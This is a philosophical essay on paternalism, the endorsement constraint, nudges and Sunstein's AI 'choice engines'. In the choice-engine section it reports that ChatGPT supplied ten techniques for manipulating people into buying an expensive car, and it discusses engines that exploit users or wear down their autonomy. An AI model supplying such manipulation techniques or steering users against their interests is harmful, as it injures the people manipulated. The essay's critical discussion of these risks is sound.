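Dworkin supports the constitutive view with an account of living well that contrasts two models. Metapsychology's *Dworkin and His Critics* explains that, on the impact model, a life is successful to the degree that the world is better for it. Alexander Fleming's life was a great success by this standard because penicillin saves lives, and it would have been just as successful if he had thought penicillin worthless. On the challenge model, living is more like a performance, and its value lies in how skilfully a person responds to her circumstances.

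Intention matters to a performance. A pianist deserves no praise for a beautiful chord she struck by falling on the keyboard. Dworkin thought that a person likewise doesn't live well by doing something that others make her do and that she sees no point in.

This is plausible for the things people do, but less so for the things that happen to them. When other people love the misanthrope, he isn't performing. Dworkin could answer that being loved is one of the circumstances he has to respond to, and that he responds badly. But even if his bad response makes his life worse, it doesn't follow that the love is worth nothing to him.

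Dworkin also uses the challenge model against a subtler policy, in which the state removes bad options so that people never think of choosing them. Sládeček (2021), in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, quotes Dworkin's reply that a challenge is not improved when it has been "narrowed, simplified and bowdlerized by others in advance". According to Sládeček, Dworkin would say this even if everyone agreed on which options were good. But every upbringing narrows the options in advance. *Liberalism and Paternalism* objects that the law inevitably helps shape people's convictions, so Dworkin needs to explain which kinds of shaping spoil the challenge and which are part of it.

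### Forced goods that people later endorse

Dworkin accepted that parents who make a child practise the piano may improve her life if she grows up to be glad of it, but he set two conditions. Her later endorsement must be genuine, meaning that it is her own judgement and not the result of brainwashing, hypnosis or fright. The coercion must also be short and limited enough to leave most of her choices open if she never endorses it, as some afternoons of piano practice would. Dworkin thought criminal penalties fail the first condition because threats damage people's ability to consider whether a change is for the better.

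*Liberalism and Paternalism* calls Dworkin's limits arbitrary, and the one on threats does look too strict. Suppose a boy goes to school only because the law will punish his parents if he doesn't. He hates the Shakespeare he has to read there, but at forty he loves it and can explain why. It is hard to believe that a threat made thirty years earlier prevents his endorsement from being genuine. Wilkinson notes that George Sher instead relies on the condition that the person now responds to reasons, and that L. W. Sumner thinks endorsement can be authentic even if it began in indoctrination. Both views would count the man's endorsement of Shakespeare as genuine.

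Arneson goes further and suggests, in a passage Sládeček quotes, that someone might come to affirm a way of life that paternalism pushed her into, when otherwise she would have drifted from one set of goals to another without endorsing any. In that case coercion would produce more endorsement than leaving her alone.

If later endorsement counts, critical paternalism defeats itself only when the person never comes to endorse the good, and a legislature would have to predict whether they will. Dworkin can still say that a legislature is badly placed to make that prediction for millions of people. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it is much closer to Mill's argument from knowledge than to the claim that forced goods cannot benefit anyone.

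### Kymlicka's version and Hurka's objection

The political philosopher Will Kymlicka gave the constraint its best-known wording. He holds that a life goes better only if the person leads it "from the inside", according to her own beliefs about value, and that a policy that overrides those beliefs is "self-defeating". He uses this to argue that the state should be neutral between ideas of the good life.

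Thomas Hurka replied that the claim has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, an activity has no value at all for someone who doesn't endorse it. On the weak version, it has some value but would have more with endorsement. Hurka thinks that only the strong version supports neutrality and that this version is absurd. Sládeček illustrates the absurdity with Kafka, Wittgenstein and the painter Francis Bacon, who were dissatisfied with some of their own masterpieces and did not approve them for the public. But these examples only show that a work can be excellent when its author disowns it. The constraint concerns whether the author's life went better for having produced the work, and someone could admire *The Trial* and still doubt that writing it made Kafka's life much better.

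Hurka's point about the weak version is better. Suppose reading philosophy is worth 10 units to a man who endorses it and 6 to a man who doesn't. The second man endorses watching television instead, and an evening of that is worth 3 to him. If we force him to read, he gains 3 units, although he would gain more if he came to endorse reading. So the weak version reduces the benefit of coercion but doesn't rule it out.

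Hurka imagines a professional philosopher whose wife forces or tricks him into reading philosophy when he badly wants to watch television. The philosopher agrees that reading is the better activity and is merely weak-willed, so Dworkin's constraint doesn't apply to him. Sládeček objects that a man might accept this from his wife but would not be satisfied if the police came to switch off his television. This is a good objection to state interference, but the reading benefits the man just as much whoever turns off the television.

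Hurka also considers a ban on the single worst activity available to a person. If that activity has negative value, moving her to a merely worthless one is an improvement, whether or not she endorses it. His example is a ban on homosexuality, whose supporters regard homosexuality as evil and not just less valuable. The inference is valid, but anyone can use it against any activity by claiming that the activity has negative value, and the supporters of this ban were wrong to claim that. Hurka adds that banning a worthless activity loses nothing of value, since endorsement cannot give it any. Sládeček answers that people enjoy trivial activities and would lose that pleasure.

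Subsidies raise fewer problems. Sládeček points out that people can approve of spending public money on old buildings they never intend to visit. They endorse the policy and think the buildings are valuable without wanting them as part of their own lives.

### Samantha

Arneson (1999), in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, argues against the constitutive view with the example of Samantha, a poet who dismisses her own excellent poem because of a silly theory of art that she never examined. He grants that she would be better off if she valued the poem, since a well-founded sense of accomplishment is itself a good. But under the constraint, the poem cannot make her life better unless she endorses it, and people can refuse to endorse things for weak or confused reasons, or for none.

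A defender of the constraint can reply, as with Kafka, that the poem is an impersonal achievement and does nothing for Samantha. Arneson answers by comparing two lives that differ only in that one contains the excellent poetry. He thinks most people would judge the life with the poetry better for the person living it, even if she disowned the poems. In his view, the constraint seems attractive because people usually get more out of things they value, and we mistake this fact about psychology for a truth about what a benefit is.

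The challenge model doesn't clearly help Dworkin here. Samantha presumably meant to write each line as she did and used considerable skill, unlike the pianist who fell on the keyboard. Her performance was fine, and she erred only in judging it afterward.

Sumner defends a weaker constraint, on which something counts as good for a person only if she has some favourable attitude towards it. Arneson argues against this with a second Samantha example. This Samantha deeply loves someone who loves her back, but she is also a Stoic who believes that emotional attachments make a life worse, and she neither endorses the relationship nor wants it. She gets plenty of pleasure and satisfaction from other parts of her life. The weaker constraint implies that the relationship has no value for her, which Arneson finds deeply implausible. Someone might suspect that such a person must be miserable, so he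 adds that an objective list can include satisfaction, and can even require a minimum of it for a good life overall, although elsewhere he is inclined to reject such minimums.

The second case is less convincing than the first. Loving someone is itself a favourable attitude, and it normally includes wanting to be with them. If Samantha doesn't want to be with this person, it is unclear that she loves them. If she does, the weaker constraint is satisfied, and her Stoicism is only a theory she holds about her feelings. The poem case avoids this problem because a person can write a poem without loving it.

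### Mistakes, changes of mind and integrity

Wilkinson argues that when people make certain important mistakes about their lives, the constraint is either not credible or too narrow to exclude as much paternalism as Dworkin wants. The motorcyclist's case shows how it can be too narrow. A helmet protects things she already endorses, so the constraint gives no reason to doubt that the helmet law could benefit her. She disagrees with the legislature about how much risk the feel of the wind is worth, but Dworkin's argument deals only with goods in which a person sees no value.

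Dworkin could widen the constraint to say that nothing benefits a person unless she also endorses how it trades one good off against another. But suppose the helmet saves her from a severe brain injury on the first day. She still thinks the law strikes the wrong balance, so the wider constraint would imply that the law did her no good, which is not credible.

Wilkinson next objects that the constraint gives no sensible results when people change their minds. Derek Parfit described poets whose judgement of their own work gets worse as they age. One such poet might love her poems at thirty but despise them at seventy, when her judgement is failing. If her latest opinion counts, decades of good work were not good for her after all. If only her opinion at the time counts, the work was still good for her, but the child who hated the piano gains nothing from being glad of it later. Dworkin could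 say that later approval creates value but later rejection doesn't destroy it, though he would then have to explain why a person has more authority over her past when she approves of it than when she rejects it.

The main argument for the constraint appeals to integrity, by which Dworkin means roughly that a person lives by her own convictions. He thinks nobody can have a better life by living against her deepest convictions than by living at peace with them. Wilkinson replies that, in the ordinary sense of integrity, other people cannot directly damage someone's integrity. If soldiers march a woman to church at gunpoint, she has not betrayed her beliefs, though she might if she went voluntarily to please her employer.

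Concern for a person's integrity can even favour coercion. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discusses a Jehovah's Witness who asks for a blood transfusion that his religious convictions forbid. Dworkin thinks the man's right of autonomy entitles him to the transfusion. But as Wilkinson observes, the man is choosing against his critical interests as he sees them, so a doctor who cared only about his integrity would refuse. Dworkin needs a right to choose to reach the humane answer, and the endorsement constraint does not provide that right.

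An appeal to deep convictions also leaves out many ordinary choices. *Liberalism and Paternalism* argues that Dworkin overlooks how often people hold relatively unreflective convictions. Someone who rides without a helmet because her friends would laugh at it is hardly acting on a deep conviction. Dworkin later based much of his moral theory on a conception of dignity, but *Does Dignity Help in Thinking about Paternalism?* argues that this conception is too undeveloped to show when one adult wrongs another by acting paternalistically.

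### Whether a person's good can leave her cold

Despite these strong objections, many people still feel that something cannot be good for a person if it does not appeal to her at all. Heathwood's carpenter, who goes through the motions of organic chemistry, is an example. The philosopher Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage her even when she was rational and aware.

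Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, separates several claims that this feeling might support. One is that a good must fit the person, but this is too metaphorical to settle much. Another is that it must be good on her own authority, but assuming this begs the question against objectivists, who deny it. Two more are that a good cannot leave her emotionally cold and that she cannot be alienated from it.

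Alwood argues that every theory of welfare has to allow some alienation. His example is John, who believes that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When an event satisfies one of his mundane desires, John admits that he had the desire and that it was satisfied, but insists that this did nothing for him. A desire theorist, who equates welfare with getting what one wants, must conclude that John has benefited and is mistaken about it. If John makes the same mistake about everything that benefits him, he is alienated from his own good in general, and subjectivists have to accept this as much as objectivists do.

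This reply counts against Dworkin's view, because John's case shows that judging something worthless need not cancel its value, even on a theory that takes attitudes very seriously. It is a weaker answer to the worry about the carpenter, because John at least wanted what he got, whereas the carpenter doesn't want to study chemistry, doesn't enjoy it, and sees no point in it. Alwood finds it plausible that nothing benefits a person who is completely alienated from it. He argues that some objectivists can agree, such as those who hold that pleasure is good whatever a person's attitude to it, since nobody can be completely alienated from her own pleasure. An objectivist who lists knowledge as a good can't make the same argument about knowledge.

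James Griffin's version of the constraint deals with the carpenter more directly. Griffin thinks that a person's good is what she would want if informed and rational, but that getting it benefits her only if she actually wants it by the time she gets it. Under the same condition, Heathwood's caviar does not benefit someone who hates it. Arneson objects to Griffin, as he does to Dworkin, that a person can fail to want something for a silly reason.

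### Conditional objectivism

Xian and Mao's proposal, in *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*, is to drop the demand for endorsement and keep only a veto. Something on the objective list benefits a person unless she would rationally reject it, once we set aside misinformation, distorted thinking and irrational psychological mechanisms. She doesn't have to want it or approve of it. The theories compare as follows:

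| The person's attitude to a good on the list | Dworkin | Arneson | Conditional objectivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees its value and wants it | Benefits her | Benefits her | Benefits her |
| Sees its value but doesn't want it | Disputed | Benefits her | Benefits her |
| Is indifferent to it | No benefit | Benefits her | Benefits her |
| Rejects it for a bad reason | No benefit | Benefits her | Benefits her |
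| Rejects it after clear and informed reflection | No benefit | Benefits her | No benefit |

Xian and Mao think Dworkin must deny that a thing benefits someone who sees its value but, perhaps through inertia, doesn't want it. That seems to be a mistake, because in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) Dworkin excludes only "some feature or component I think has no value", and this person thinks the thing has value. Griffin, unlike Dworkin, requires her to want it.

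Their theory handles Samantha's poem well, because a silly theory that she never examined is not a rational ground for rejecting anything. It also gives a reflective person's considered judgement a weight that Arneson's theory does not. Unlike Railton, who works out what is good from an idealised person's desires, they start with a list of goods and use idealised judgement only to remove items from it. So they need only ask whether a fully informed Samantha would still reject one particular good, and don't have to describe everything she would want.

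The carpenter remains a problem for the theory. If he has studied chemistry, thought about it and rejected it as worthless for him, the theory implies that it does him no good. But if he is merely indifferent to chemistry, the theory still counts it as a benefit. Wilkinson's question about changes of mind also applies, since a person may rationally reject something at thirty and rationally accept it at sixty.

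A deeper difficulty is how to tell rational rejection from irrational rejection. Xian and Mao want a procedural test, under which a person must be informed, clear-headed and free of distortion, but her reasons need not be correct. A test that required correct reasons would need a theory of which reasons are correct, and everything would again depend on the list. Yet they classify the Stoic Samantha's rejection of love as irrational because it rests on "a mistaken philosophical belief". A Stoic could have read widely, reflected for years, and made no error except, perhaps, about Stoicism. Her rejection should then count as rational under a procedural test, and love should not benefit her, which is the result that Arneson found so implausible. Xian and Mao accept that there is a large grey area, and mention hedonists and nihilists who reject friendship or knowledge on philosophical grounds,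 but the Stoic surely belongs in it too.

They also face the objection that their theory changes very little, since hardly anyone would rationally reject health, friendship or knowledge. They reply with the example of a state that treats the nuclear family as the best form of intimacy and disadvantages people who live in other ways. On their view, someone who has reflected on the nuclear family and rejected it can block the state's justification. But this person rejects only one form of intimacy, and an objectivist like Lewinsohn-Zamir already allows each good to take many forms.

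For the same reason, conditional objectivism does not protect the motorcyclist from the helmet law. Xian and Mao say that nobody would reject health or personal safety after rational reflection, and the motorcyclist doesn't reject them. The Sikh rider doesn't either, but he values wearing his turban more than his safety. The theory lets each of them reject a good entirely, but not decide how much it counts against other goods.

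## Correcting preferences by the person's own standards

On a subjective theory of welfare, the motorcyclist decides how much the feel of the wind counts against her safety. But hardly anyone who holds such a theory thinks people always benefit from getting what they want at the moment. If her preferences can be mistaken by her own standards, someone else could notice the mistake and improve her life by correcting it without asking her. A paternalist can therefore argue for overruling her without relying on a list of goods, by claiming to know what she really wants better than her choices show.

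### What can be wrong with a preference

*The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood, 2005) describes two people for whom getting what they want would be bad. One is thirsty and wants to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. The other knows he needs his tooth drilled but avoids the dentist because he dreads it. The first man's desire comes from a false belief and the second's from weakness of will. Many philosophers conclude that only informed and rational desires count. James Griffin called the objection to counting actual desires "overwhelming".

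Heathwood thinks a theory of actual desires can handle both cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that quenching his thirst is worth 5 units to the man at the river, and that the illness would frustrate other desires worth 30 to him. The drink itself is good for him, but drinking leaves him 25 units worse off overall. His actual desires already count against drinking, so there is no need to ask what an idealised version of him would want.

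A bystander who pulls the man away from the river therefore benefits him even on a theory that never corrects desires. But Heathwood does not favor interference. He imagines someone who buys a vacuum-powered haircutting device because of a late-night infomercial. If the buyer can afford the device and is still glad to have it when it arrives, Heathwood says, the purchase was good for him.

Preferences shaped by deprivation are harder to correct this way, because satisfying them may not frustrate any of the person's other preferences. Xian and Mao quote a passage about landless labourers, servants and "the subjugated housewife", who may have learned to want no more than they are likely to get. If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, then someone who wants very little can be doing well in a miserable situation.

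Jon Elster illustrated adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. But people also adjust their aims to their circumstances sensibly. A dancer who injures her knee may set out to develop a love of choreography, which Elster would call character planning and would not criticise. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) asks how the two cases differ, since in both the preference changed because an option was closed. Colburn answers that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he saw that he thought so only because they were out of reach, whereas the dancer knows why she took up choreography. The difference can't just be that the fox's preference changed unconsciously, because most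 preferences form unconsciously, including the desire for food.

We can know what is wrong with how a preference arose without knowing what the person would want otherwise. The fox in Aesop's fable had an earlier preference to go back to, because he wanted the grapes before he gave up on them. Someone who grew up in deprivation may have no earlier preference, so anyone who wants to correct her preferences has to work out what she would have wanted if she had grown up differently.

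### Arneson's idealised preferences and Griffin's condition

Before he adopted an objective list theory of welfare, Richard Arneson equated welfare with the satisfaction of "ideally considered preferences" in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989). These are the preferences a person would have after deliberating thoroughly with all the relevant information, calmly, clearly and without errors of reasoning. He counted only self-interested preferences for things the person wants for their own sake, and weighted each by its importance to that person.

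The preferences of this idealised self can differ greatly from the person's own. Arneson imagines being attached to cheap thrills that he would not want after ideal deliberation. He therefore distinguishes first-best from second-best preferences. First-best preferences are those he would have if deliberation could correct his actual ones without effort or expense. Second-best preferences also take account of how stubbornly he would resist the correction, what it would take to educate him out of that resistance, and how likely anyone is to do so in his lifetime. A friend choosing a birthday present solely to advance his welfare should probably give him a bottle of jug wine rather than a volume of Shelley, even though the Shelley would satisfy his first-best preference.

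This is a sensible way to choose a present, but it has the odd consequence that what is good for a person depends partly on what other people are prepared to do to him. If the government offered an effective course in Romantic poetry and was likely to enrol him, Shelley might become the better present. So a state that finds a cheap way to change people's tastes also gains a stronger argument that changing them would be good for them.

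It is also hard to say how full information would change someone. To compare life in a convent with life at sea, she would have to know what living each is like, and learning all that might leave her caring about quite different things. Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces the appeal of desire theories to the thought that we should not judge a person's life by ends completely alien to her own. But if her idealised self has changed enough, its ends could be as alien to her as anything on an objective list.

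In other cases ideal deliberation changes too little. Xian and Mao report that Arneson hoped such deliberation would restore the ambitions of oppressed people, but later accepted that some damage may be irreversible. A person could know all the facts, think perfectly clearly, and still wholeheartedly endorse narrow desires that resulted from injustice. A subjective theory then implies that she is living a good life, which was one of Arneson's reasons for abandoning subjectivism.

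Griffin requires the ideal desire to become an actual one, which limits the first kind of departure. In an example from Xian and Mao, someone's idealised self would want him to study quantum physics, but making him study it does him no good while he has no interest in it. Heathwood rejects idealisation but sets a similar condition, counting a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it when he gets what he wanted.

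Griffin's condition rules out some paternalism, but less than one might expect. The man at the river already wants not to be ill, so nobody has to give him a new desire before stopping him from drinking. And a school could make a boy study physics until he loved it, and by then the condition would be met.

### Coercion for people's own ends

The philosopher Sarah Conly takes this line of thought furthest. In *Against Autonomy: Justifying Coercive Paternalism* (2012), she argues that people often fail to achieve their own ends because they choose the wrong means, and that the law may sometimes force them to do what those ends require. This is weak paternalism, because it corrects people's means and not their ends, but it uses bans and mandates. For example, a smoker who wishes he had never started and has been unable to stop would learn nothing new from a warning about lung cancer. A ban on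 cigarettes might help him quit, as he wants to.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that Conly proposes a cost-benefit test and denies that an appeal to choice can generally override it. He places her among the "coercive paternalists", who find it odd to collect evidence that people make harmful mistakes and then insist on leaving people free to make them. Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes, who take a similar view, accuse advocates of milder measures of holding back from stronger ones.

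Conly's argument is hard to dismiss as elitism. If the smoker asks who the legislature is to tell him how to live, it can reply that it is going by what he wants himself. He may still have a right to decide badly, but he can't complain that it has imposed someone else's values on him.

A ban applies to everyone, but people have different goals. Suppose that 70 of 100 smokers want to stop and would each gain 10 units from a ban, while the other 30 have thought about it, prefer to smoke, and would each lose 8. The ban's total benefit of 700 units would exceed its total harm of 240. If only 20 wanted to stop, the benefit would fall to 200 units and the harm would rise to 640. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, similarly concludes that the welfare case for coercion is stronger when all or most people err, and that milder measures are often better when people differ.

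But even when the ban passes, the 30 contented smokers are worse off by their own standards. The legislature can justify the ban to the other 70 by appealing to their own ends, but it can justify it to these 30 only by appealing to other people's. A helmet law might serve the ends of riders who underestimate the danger or keep forgetting their helmets, but the motorcyclist does neither, so she is in the same position as the 30.

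### Better off, as judged by themselves

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler try to respect such differences by using nudges, which steer people towards an option without forbidding the others. Reminders, warnings and default settings are all nudges. In *Nudge* (2008), they call this approach "libertarian paternalism" and say it aims to make choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein explains this test by sorting cases into three kinds.

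In the first kind, people already have a clear preference and the nudge helps them satisfy it. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication, but sometimes forgets. His doctor sends him text messages, and he is very glad to get them.

In the second kind, people have a self-control problem and know it. Ted smokes, wishes he didn't, and has been unable to quit. When the government puts graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets, he can't bear to look at them, so he stops smoking and is glad.

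Cases of the third kind involve people who have no settled preference until the nudge gives them one. For example, if Mary's employer automatically enrolls her in a Bronze health insurance plan, which is cheap but covers less, she prefers Bronze and has no interest in switching. If the employer enrolls her in a Gold plan, which costs more and covers more, she prefers Gold. Either default passes the test of making her better off as judged by herself, so the employer cannot use that test to choose between them.

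Sunstein accepts this. He says that the test still excludes some options, since a plan would fail if Mary disliked it after being enrolled, and that to choose among the rest we have to consider her welfare directly. But people disagree about what welfare is, and the test was appealing partly because it seemed to let planners avoid that dispute. *Hayekian Behavioral Economics* proposes looking instead at what people choose when they are consistent, informed, unbiased, choosing actively and paying attention to everything relevant. If most employees who compare the plans carefully pick Silver, that is a reason to make Silver the default. However, this is evidence about other employees, and Mary may not be like them.

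A nudge can also change a preference that was already clear. In an example of Sunstein's, Jonathan likes talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off, and afterwards he can't imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings made him worse off by his earlier judgement but better off by his later one. Most people will side with the later Jonathan, but probably because they think using a phone while driving is dangerous, not because later judgements are generally more reliable. Sunstein himself recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother.

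### Sugden's objection

The economist Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that *Nudge* uses the test in two different senses. The first relies on people's own acknowledgement that they lack self-control, as with Ted. Sugden thinks this sense is coherent but covers few cases. The second relies on people's latent preferences, those they would reveal if they were fully informed and made no psychological errors. It covers far more cases, but a planner has to work out what the latent preferences are. In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) argues that the book would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either sense. A reader might accept the principle while thinking about smokers who want to quit, and not notice when it is applied to diners who have never complained about what they eat.

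Sunstein replies that self-control problems are common. He surveyed about 200 people online, asking whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 percent said they did. Sugden objects that the question covered any issue, "large or small", and began by telling respondents that many people believe they have one, which is itself a nudge. He would prefer to count people who use devices to restrain themselves. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that locked a gambler's account for a fixed period. Users locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one user in 900. This figure probably understates the problem, since pressing the button takes some self-control, but Sunstein's survey doesn't show how many people would welcome being nudged.

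Sunstein also says that he and Thaler accept the charge of paternalism, and that they devised the test to limit what paternalists may do, not to escape the charge. He compares a nudge to a GPS device, which he calls paternalistic about means because it is meant to find a better route than the driver would, but leaves the destination to her. Sugden answers that drivers choose to use a GPS device, just as they choose to buy a road atlas or hire a mechanic, and that if all such expertise is paternalistic, the word has no useful meaning. He seems right. On Gerald Dworkin's conditions, the device isn't paternalistic, because the driver consents to it and it doesn't interfere with her. This reasoning doesn't extend to a default that its designer counts on her not noticing.

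Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about whether latent preferences exist. Sunstein thinks it is often reasonable to say that people have preferences which bias or ignorance prevents them from satisfying. Sugden holds that psychology doesn't support the idea that each of us has an inner rational agent whose stable preferences get distorted when we express them. He uses another of Sunstein's examples, a seriously ill man named Thomas who is unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it, stressing what he stands to lose without it, and he agrees. Sunstein assumes that Thomas will be content with this decision, and that he would have been equally content if the doctor had advised against the operation. Sugden points out that, shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a website that presents the same facts the other way round, and wish he had refused. Somebody has to decide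 which of these judgements counts, and Thomas can't settle that himself, because his judgement changes with how the facts are presented.

Sugden is more convincing than Sunstein about Thomas, and Sunstein concedes much of the argument when he admits that the test gives no unique answer in such cases. But Sugden's objection doesn't apply to Luke's case, as Sugden agrees. The test works best for people who have already made clear what they want, and a planner has the least to decide about them.

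### Choice engines

Another weakness of nudges is that most of them treat everyone alike, which Sunstein now hopes artificial intelligence can change. His *Brave New World?* (2024) cites evidence that calorie labels have more effect on people without self-control problems than on people with them. If so, the labels may change the diets of people who were already eating sensibly and only make the others feel ashamed. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them. A nudge can therefore make people worse off overall even when its average effect looks good.

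Sunstein's remedy is the "choice engine", a system that uses information about a person and her preferences to recommend what she should choose. He first described it, more briefly, in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024). A laptop buyer might ask for a price under $1,200, a weight under three pounds and at least eight hours of battery life, and the engine would offer a few models. A large language model can do this too, and Sunstein was pleased with the dogs that ChatGPT suggested for his house in the suburbs.

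Sunstein wants choice engines not only to filter products by features such as price and weight, but also to correct for missing information and for biases such as unrealistic optimism, limited attention and present bias (giving too little weight to the future). He calls the resulting harms to a person's future self "internalities". Suppose a fuel-efficient car costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 over ten years. A buyer might ignore the savings, but an engine could rank the car as "Best For You" even if she would never have considered it. One study Sunstein cites found that car buyers would pay only 16 to 39 cents more up front to save a dollar in discounted future fuel costs. He also cites research in which buyers respond quite strongly to fuel prices, so the size of this bias is uncertain.

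How much freedom the buyer keeps depends on the design:

- Some engines merely offer a menu of options and are not paternalistic at all.
- A mildly paternalistic engine might recommend one option, or make it the default, while leaving the rest easy to choose.
- A moderately paternalistic engine puts obstacles in the way of choices it rates as bad, for instance by asking "are you sure you want to?" or requiring several clicks.
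- A highly paternalistic engine forbids every option but the one it rates best, or makes the others extremely hard to choose.

Sunstein favours considerable freedom of choice because people care about different things. But he treats this as a presumption that evidence about welfare can override, and he thinks mandates and bans are sometimes justified.

Sunstein names three dangers of choice engines. They may be too coarse, for example if they rely on a few cues such as age and income. They may be biased, since language models already show some human biases. And their builders may want to exploit users instead of helping them. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car, it supplied ten techniques, with some remarks about ethics at the beginning and end. He wants consumer protection law updated for AI, and suggests that it might restrict hidden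 fees and options that are clearly worse than others on offer.

These dangers come from engines that are badly made or badly meant, but even an accurate engine built in good faith needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. Sunstein acknowledges this in the case of present bias. He imagines a man, John, who regards himself next year as a different person who deserves less of his attention. If John is right, neglecting his future isn't an error. Sunstein assumes instead that a rational agent adds up the welfare of his present and future selves, with a reasonable discount. That may well be correct, but it is a claim about how John ought to value his life, so an engine that relies on it is not correcting John by his own standards. The same assumption could lead an engine to classify the motorcyclist's fondness for the wind as present bias and recommend that she buy a car, even though she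 knows the risks and accepts them.

Personalisation wouldn't help with Mary either. More data about her would help an engine find a preference she already has, but on Sunstein's description she has none until somebody enrols her in a plan.

### Whether an opt-out is enough

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that choice engines can respect autonomy and dignity as well as improve welfare. He presents Mill and Hayek as defending freedom of choice on the basis of what choosers know, and thinks personalised engines can preserve that freedom while making up for what choosers don't know. *Brave New Nudge*, a reply from the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists, objects that this approach preserves the less important part of what Mill valued.

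The reply quotes Sunstein's remark that the words of *On Liberty* "are epistemic, but the music is romantic", and accuses him of working only with the words. It relies on a passage in which Mill says that perception, judgement and even moral preference are exercised only in making a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. This argument concerns what choosing does to the chooser over time. It differs from Mill's argument that people know their own circumstances best, which weakens if an engine knows them better, and slightly from his claim that a person's way of living is best because it is their own.

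A woman who accepts an engine's advice about a car may get a better car and lose nothing that matters. But if she accepts its advice on every important decision for ten years, the Cosmos Institute thinks, she may lose the ability to judge whether the advice is any good. She could still opt out, but without that judgement, opting out would do her little good. She would also be easier to exploit if the engine began to serve someone else's interests. The reply describes this as a gain in agency, the capacity to get what one wants, and a loss of autonomy, the capacity to determine what to want.

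This is a good objection to the claim that an opt-out is enough, but it depends on a prediction about how people will use the effort they save. Someone who doesn't spend her weekend comparing cars may spend it thinking about her marriage. Much of the Cosmos Institute's evidence is also about something other than how people work out what they value. It cites a 2025 study in which high-school students using ChatGPT did 48 percent better on practice assignments and 17 percent worse on exams taken without it, which suggests that people don't acquire a skill they never practise.

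Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, also worries about nudging on the scale that AI allows, which he calls "autocomplete for life", but he thinks that people who refuse help from AI may become unable to act effectively as life gets more complicated. He disputes Sunstein's argument that nudges are inevitable because every choice has to be presented in some way. Many old cities have a layout that nobody planned, and a choice can likewise have a form that nobody designed to steer people. Koralus adds that framing effects are hard to find and that some weaken with experience, so many choices would come out roughly the same however they were presented.

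Koralus wants AI systems to ask questions and help people inquire for themselves, as Socrates did, instead of steering them towards an answer chosen in advance. People using such a system would exercise the faculties that the Cosmos Institute is worried about. The choice of questions can also steer people, though presumably less than a ranking that marks one option as best. Answering questions would also take more of their time, and many people don't want to be questioned about which refrigerator to buy.

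Sunstein answers on behalf of those people by distinguishing choosing from choosing whether to choose. He thinks that if someone would prefer not to make a decision, respecting that preference is the opposite of paternalism. In *Brave New World?* he suggests that buyers might pick between an engine called Keep It Simple and one called Tell Me Everything, or that an AI might assign them to whichever they would choose if they were informed and unbiased. This is reasonable for someone who has bought several refrigerators and knows that she hates doing it. But a person who has followed an engine's advice for ten years may prefer not to choose because she has lost the habit of choosing. Her case would then resemble Mary's, because the guidance would have partly produced her approval of it.

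## Gerald Dworkin on which preferences are a person's own

A woman who has followed an engine's advice for ten years may prefer not to choose for herself. To say whether that preference deserves respect, we need an account of what makes a preference hers. Gerald Dworkin began working on one in the 1970s, and its best-known version is in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). Over that time he moved from what was mainly a test for desires to what is mainly a test for people, and the change affects what deference requires.

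Dworkin, Harry Frankfurt and Wright Neely independently proposed "hierarchical" accounts of autonomy in the early 1970s. Taylor's *Introduction* (2005) to a collection on personal autonomy describes what they share. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as wanting to smoke. A second-order desire is about a first-order one, such as wanting to want to smoke. On these accounts, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire that moves her to act if she endorses having it.

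### Authenticity plus independence

In "Autonomy and Behavior Control" (1976), Dworkin starts from the fact that nobody chooses their motives from nothing. People grow up with particular parents, siblings and biology, and find themselves wanting things. If autonomy required us to have chosen our desires, nobody would be autonomous. But we can judge the desires we have. The textbook *Exotic Journeys* quotes Dworkin's example of a man who wants to learn to ski and then realises he wants to because he envies a brother who has always excelled at sports. He can wish that envy didn't move him, or he can reaffirm the desire.

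Dworkin held that a person's attitude toward a desire determines whether it is "his", and he called this condition authenticity. Even a reaction that someone can't control can meet it. A smoker who can't quit by willpower might choose a treatment that makes tobacco nauseating. He can't switch the nausea off, but he wanted it to influence him, so it counts as his.

Dworkin added a second condition, procedural independence, because other people can interfere with how someone comes to endorse a desire. If the government and the cigarette industry hid the evidence that smoking is harmful, a smoker might be happy with his habit only because they had deceived him. Iosa (2017), in *Autonomía personal y reflexión*, reports that Dworkin counts hypnosis, deception and subliminal influence as interference, but not education, argument or setting an example. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), Dworkin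 again required both identification with one's motives and limits on how that identification comes about.

Dworkin held that, under this formula, a drug addict who cannot stop but wants to be an addict is autonomous, although he isn't free. He said the same of a contented slave. He also thought we could hold the addict responsible for being that kind of person, because the addict's actions express his own view of what should motivate him.

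### Why Dworkin revised the formula

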